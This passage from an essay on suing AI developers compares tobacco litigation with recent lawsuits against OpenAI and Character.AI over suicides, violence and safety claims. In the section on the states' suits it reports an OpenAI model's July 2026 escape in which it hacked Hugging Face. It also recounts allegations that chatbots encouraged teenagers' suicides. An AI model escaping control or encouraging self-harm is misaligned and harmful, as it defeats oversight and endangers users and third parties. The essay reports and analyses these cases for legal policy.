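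The Master Settlement Agreement needed no vote in Congress. The four largest cigarette makers promised the 46 states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, in addition to the roughly $40 billion promised to the four states that had settled earlier. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, annual payments continue as long as the companies in the agreement sell cigarettes in the United States. The companies gave up billboards, cartoons, paid placement in films and most sponsorship, and closed three industry organisations. They also paid about $1.5 billion to set up an anti-smoking foundation and had to publish their documents. The resulting archive holds nearly 15 million documents. In return, the states gave up past and future claims for the cost of treating smokers. Individual smokers received nothing from the settlement but could still sue.

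The states took a share of the companies' future cigarette revenue rather than their existing cash, and the payments shrink when the companies sell fewer cigarettes. Lester and Cork report that the states had received $138.8 billion by April 2020, less than projected, because people smoked less and the four largest makers lost market share.

This arrangement let the states collect far more than they could have taken at once without risking bankruptcies. It also gave them a reason to want cigarette sales to continue. It would not work after an AI disaster that destroyed the developer's business or made the public unwilling to let the developer keep selling the product.

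The states were free to spend the settlement money on anything. Over the following two decades they put only 2.6% of their revenue from the settlement and tobacco taxes into preventing smoking or helping people quit. New York spent $700,000 of its share on sprinklers for a public golf course.

### Making small manufacturers set money aside

A manufacturer outside the agreement could sell cheap cigarettes, take the profits, and be judgment-proof by the time the cancers appeared and anyone sued. The agreement therefore included a model statute, which Hering describes. Under the statute, a manufacturer must either join the agreement or deposit a fixed amount in escrow for every cigarette it sells in the state. It collects the interest, and after 25 years it gets the deposit back unless the state has won a judgment or settlement for health costs.

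The agreement gives states a strong reason to enforce their statutes. If the participating companies lose market share because of the rules, their annual payment can fall by three times the percentage they lost. A 5% loss would reduce an $8 billion payment by $1.2 billion. States that enforced their statutes diligently are exempt, so the other states share the whole reduction, and any one of them can lose its entire payment for the year.

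The first version released any deposit above the state's share of what the manufacturer would have paid under the national agreement. Missouri's share was slightly over 2%, so a company that sold almost all its cigarettes there could get nearly 98% of its deposit back. All but one of the states have since closed this loophole. Foreign manufacturers were also hard to sue, so states began listing approved brands and refusing tax stamps to the rest.

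The same approach could make AI developers set money aside before they cause harm or a court finds them at fault. But while cigarettes do fairly predictable damage per pack, a deposit based on an AI company's sales would not reflect how dangerous its models were, and would probably be too small to cover a catastrophe.

### Awards too large to collect

In 2000 a Florida jury ordered the cigarette makers to pay $144.8 billion in punitive damages to a class of sick smokers in *Engle v. Liggett Group*. That was more than 11,000 times the $12.7 million in compensatory damages it had awarded to the smokers who represented the class. Florida's supreme court threw out the punitive award in 2006, partly because it would have bankrupted some of the companies. Weil's near-miss damages could meet the same objection in states that do not allow punitive awards to bankrupt a defendant.

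The court broke up the class but let its members sue individually and rely on the first jury's findings that smoking causes certain diseases and that the companies had concealed information. By July 2019, 258 of these cases had gone to trial, with 102 wins for each side and 54 mistrials. The companies had paid more than $800 million by late 2018. The original case was filed in 1994, so some successful claimants waited over twenty years.

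Another jury, in the Los Angeles case *Bullock v. Philip Morris*, came close to applying the economic theory behind Weil's proposal. It calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians made ill by tobacco ever sues. It then multiplied a typical $1 million compensatory award by 28,000 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion in punitive damages, as *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* recounts. The trial judge cut this to $28 million. After *Philip Morris v. Williams* barred juries from punishing defendants for harm to people outside the suit, a second jury awarded $13.8 million.

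Even an award that an appeals court later overturns can ruin a company, because a defendant usually has to post a bond covering the judgment to stop the plaintiff from collecting during the appeal. Florida's legislature capped the bond for punitive damages in class actions at $100 million shortly before the *Engle* award, and most states now have some limit. In 2003, when an Illinois judge demanded a $12 billion bond from Philip Morris, the company warned that it might miss its next settlement payment. States that had sued the company a few years earlier now needed it to stay solvent, and attorneys general from more than thirty states supported a smaller bond.

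In March 2019 Quebec's court of appeal upheld an award of about C$13.5 billion to smokers in class actions that had begun in 1998. Canada's three main tobacco manufacturers promptly obtained court protection from their creditors, which froze the award and suits by all ten provinces. *Perspective on Cancer Control*, an article on Canadian tobacco policy, puts the provinces' combined claims at more than C$500 billion. In 2025 an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion, with about C$24 billion going to the provinces and territories and about C$4 billion to the Quebec smokers. The provinces and territories will therefore receive less than 5% of what the provinces had claimed, much of it from the companies' future profits.

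### Prices, smoking and profits

American cigarette makers raised prices by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000, an increase that Engstrom and Rabin attribute to the settlement. Studies consistently find that a 10% price rise reduces smoking by 3% to 5%, with larger effects on young and poor people. The economists Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon, whom Engstrom and Rabin cite, concluded that the state settlements significantly reduced smoking, mostly by raising prices. In a 2014 report, the Surgeon General also judged that litigation had reduced tobacco use by raising prices.

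The longer-term decline in smoking is much larger, but the settlement explains only part of it. The attorneys general's association reports that cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. But consumption per adult had been falling since the 1960s. Thirty-eight states raised tobacco taxes substantially between 1988 and 1998, and many places banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars. Engstrom and Rabin argue that lawsuits helped make such measures politically possible by exposing what the companies had done. This seems plausible, but it makes the effect of the litigation even harder to separate from that of the laws. Some cities had also restricted smoking before the state suits began.

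A rough calculation suggests that smokers paid most of the settlement costs. Americans bought an average of about 25 billion packs a year over the past half-century. The settlements with all fifty states came to about $246 billion over 25 years, nearly $10 billion a year, or about 40 cents a pack. Even if sales were a fifth below that average, the cost would be about 50 cents a pack, less than half the price increase. The calculation leaves out legal fees and the profit lost when people quit, so it does not show that the companies gained overall, but all of the major defendants remained solvent.

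## The record so far: lawsuits against AI companies and their means to pay

American states are suing technology companies much as they once sued cigarette makers, beginning with social media. In October 2023 dozens of attorneys general sued Meta, alleging that it had made Facebook and Instagram addictive and misled the public about the harm to children. In March 2026 juries found social media companies liable for harm to minors, awarding $375 million in New Mexico and $6 million in California, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. On 26 August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general. Colorado's attorney general said the same day that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern", as Whitford and Miller reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (2026).

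By then, private plaintiffs and Florida were already suing AI companies.

| Filed | Plaintiff and defendant | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia against Character Technologies and Google | A Character.AI chatbot led her 14-year-old son to kill himself |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine against OpenAI | ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide |
| April 2026 | Families from Tumbler Ridge, Canada, against OpenAI | The company flagged a future mass shooter's account but did not alert the authorities |
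| 1 June 2026 | Florida against OpenAI | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that OpenAI marketed as safe |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states against OpenAI | The company made unfounded claims about safety |
| 23 October 2026 | Texas against OpenAI | The company deceived consumers about its safeguards |
| 12 November 2026 | Four nonprofits against five AI companies | Developing more advanced models endangers the public |

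### How fast the cases are moving

The attorneys general took less than three years to get a settlement from Meta and four and a half years to get one from the tobacco companies. They also sued over AI much earlier. Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after ChatGPT came out, whereas Mississippi sued the cigarette makers 44 years after the 1950 cancer studies. The eight states that sued in October use the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

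Getting to trial takes longer. Many of the private suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against the company and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Lawyers were still filing new ones in October, and by then OpenAI had released several newer models. But coordination should help the plaintiffs because their lawyers can share evidence and costs, whereas tobacco plaintiffs' lawyers often had to start from nothing.

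The main early ruling came in Garcia's case. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", in a passage quoted by Futurism. She also held that the chatbot was a product, which allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims. Character.AI settled this case and four others in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision, and other judges are free to disagree. The free speech argument has come up again in a suit against OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

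Section 230 is a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. It will probably help AI companies less than it helps social media companies because, as The Next Web points out, a chatbot writes its own answers.

As in the tobacco litigation, the states have avoided some of the hardest problems individual plaintiffs face. Most of the new suits rely on consumer protection law, so a state can win by showing that OpenAI misled the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Texas wants up to $10,000 for each violation, as Smalley reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). If a court counted a million violations, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. Texas also wants OpenAI to get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert, which would in effect regulate the company through a lawsuit.

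Iowa has added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The eight states also cite OpenAI's admissions about its model's escape in July 2026, when the model hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The escape is the closest any of these suits comes to the near misses in Weil's theory, although the states are not seeking damages based on the catastrophe that might have happened.

### What a chat log can prove

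AI companies can often produce every word their model wrote, whereas a smoker's lawyer had no record of how each cigarette affected the client. On 9 April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, and the judge gave OpenAI until 17 April to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But chat logs can't show what would have happened if the model had answered differently.

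Causation is the main difficulty in the suicide cases. In the Raine suit, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT told Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a choice that breaks the causal chain, though with exceptions. His parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, but they must persuade a jury that he would probably not have died when he did if OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

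Other families may find this easier. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, says 15-year-old Mathias Habib had no history of mental health problems and reports that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably look for one. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that the two sides in the California social media cases have fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Tobacco companies' lawyers took a similar approach in Rose Cipollone's case.

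The leniency on causation that Ramakrishnan describes could help these families. For example, if a company failed to warn of a danger, courts often presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, his crewmates didn't notice for hours, and the captain didn't go back to look for him. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but a federal appeals court still made the shipping company pay full damages.

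He would also let a jury infer negligence when a model does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The plaintiff wouldn't need an expert to explain what the developer should have done, which matters because many qualified experts used to work for AI companies or depend on them for access to models. The inference would help prove carelessness, but the Raines would still have to deal with Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts.

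### When the user harms someone else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit over her death is in state court, and one over his is in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to delay the federal case for the state one (Daily Journal, 2026), so two juries could reach different conclusions about the same conversations. Adams's side has an advantage because nobody can blame her for how her son used a chatbot, but it must show that OpenAI is responsible for a killing he carried out.

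In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", as reported in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). The families will still have to show that the police would have acted on a report and prevented the attack.

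When nobody knows which model a criminal used, the victims may not know which developer to sue. Courts faced a similar problem with DES, a drug that many companies sold to pregnant women and that injured some of their daughters. By the time the daughters fell ill, many couldn't find out who had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them collect damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Under this rule, if an unidentified model had helped a hacker do $10 million of damage, a developer with 40% of the market would pay $4 million.

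The comparison is weak, however. The DES pills were essentially identical, so market share was a fair guide to how much harm each company had done. AI models have very different safeguards, so the rule would make a careful developer pay for attacks that its own model would not have helped with. The rule also wouldn't help a victim who couldn't show that the hacker had used AI.

### Causation in a one-off catastrophe

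If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might find logs or a confession, but they could not compare disease rates the way epidemiologists did for smokers and nonsmokers.

Experiments could fill part of this gap. Suppose researchers ask novices to attempt a harmless substitute for one step in making a pathogen. Without the model, 10% succeed, and with it, 25% do. The relative rate is 2.5, and the formula used for smokers gives

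(2.5 − 1) / 2.5 = 60%

so the model accounts for 60% of the successes among novices who used it. If 20% had succeeded without the model, the figure would be only 20%. A court might reasonably distrust either number, since a real attacker may be more skilled or more determined than a volunteer, and one step is not a whole attack. But an experiment like this may be the best general evidence available, and the company most likely to have run it is the defendant.

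A court might still hold a developer responsible for a deliberate attack. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which Ramakrishnan cites, Florida's supreme court held that an organisation that possessed anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. That duty could plausibly extend to model weights that could help someone make a biological weapon, though the plaintiffs would still have to prove causation.

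### What the companies knew

AI executives have been much more open about the risks of their products than cigarette makers, who hid what they knew. Texas's complaint begins with Sam Altman's remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four, as Swenson noted in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

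Such statements help plaintiffs show that a harm was foreseeable, and could also support punitive damages. They could weaken the states' allegations of deception, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a danger that its chief executive has announced. The states can reasonably answer that Altman was talking about the fate of civilisation, and that a parent who heard him would have learned nothing about whether ChatGPT might discuss suicide with a lonely teenager.

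Safety tests can also help either side. The Raines allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cut months of planned safety tests to a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and pointed to its published results.

### Will lawsuits discourage safety research?

Ramakrishnan worries that AI developers will avoid researching the dangers of their systems, because such research can give plaintiffs evidence. Makers of cars and chemicals have similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test their products and disclose the results. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure, and society depends on them to discover risks that few outsiders have the expertise or access to study.

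A developer that finds, as in the pathogen experiment, that its model accounts for 60% of novices' successes has a useful safety result, but also strong evidence against it in a later lawsuit. Similarly, the families' claim in the Tumbler Ridge case is stronger because OpenAI's monitoring flagged the account, so a company worried only about lawsuits might prefer to monitor less.

On the other hand, the Raines' lawyers are attacking OpenAI for testing too little. This gives developers a reason to run the tests a jury would expect, but much less reason to investigate dangers nobody else has thought of, since they are unlikely to be criticized for not looking. Those investigations may matter most for catastrophic risks.

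Strict liability would only partly solve the problem, because companies would still have reason to avoid creating evidence of causation, and evidence that a company knew about a danger could still increase the damages. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead require extra damages when a developer fails to discover and disclose harm it has caused, or hasn't hired independent experts to look for risks. After a catastrophe, directors who hadn't hired such experts could be personally liable. He doubts that this would fully offset the incentive to avoid looking, but a company that could still pay would at least lose money by not looking.

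### Insurance and the trillion-dollar case

The current suits mostly concern deaths, delusions and violence affecting one person or a small group. Large companies can afford to lose many such cases. A $1 trillion harm would be about 2,700 times as large as the New Mexico verdict, and we can't infer from the litigation so far how a court would handle it.

Insurance would pay for very little of a $1 trillion loss. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would be only 0.03% of the loss. OpenAI may have bought more cover since then, but it would need thousands of times as much to cover the whole loss. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had considered self-insurance, either by setting aside investors' money or by creating its own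 insurance subsidiary. Setting money aside makes smaller claims more likely to be paid, but it adds no outside money and gives no independent insurer a reason to inspect the company's safety measures.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. The exclusions would mainly affect companies that use AI. If a company's AI agent injures a customer, the company may have to pay the claim itself, and if it can't, the customer has more reason to sue the developer.

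Insurers worry most that many customers could suffer losses at the same time. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, about 100 of them will make claims, and the insurer will almost certainly pay between $70 million and $130 million. Now suppose they all use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it fails everywhere at once. The expected loss is $100 million in both cases, but now the insurer will pay either nothing or $10 billion. It therefore needs far more capital to sell the same policies, and must charge more or refuse to sell them.

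Florida and Texas also want to hold Altman personally liable. No executive's fortune would make much difference to a trillion-dollar debt. But the threat of personal liability could still influence decisions, since even an executive who expects any disaster to bankrupt the company would have a personal reason to make one less likely.

### Asking a court to stop development

The nonprofits that sued on 12 November are trying to prevent the harm instead. Public Citizen and three other groups want a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law and allege that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their own property, including computer systems.

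An order of this kind wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. But the groups must first show they are entitled to sue, which under this law requires a loss of money or property. According to Swenson, they claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Persuading a judge to halt one of the country's largest industries because of harm that hasn't happened yet looks much harder, and no cigarette plaintiff achieved anything comparable.

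### Bills that would change the rules

Congress could make these suits easier or harder to win. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would settle a question that Judge Conway could decide only for her own case. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many claims over mistakes their AI makes when professionals such as doctors use it, if the developers publish certain information about their models and don't act recklessly.

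Neither bill would make developers insure against a catastrophe. A federal law could override the state laws behind most of the current suits. In December 2025 President Trump told officials to draft legislation that would override state AI laws that conflict with his policy, but not child safety laws. Any bill the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse when its term ends in January 2027.
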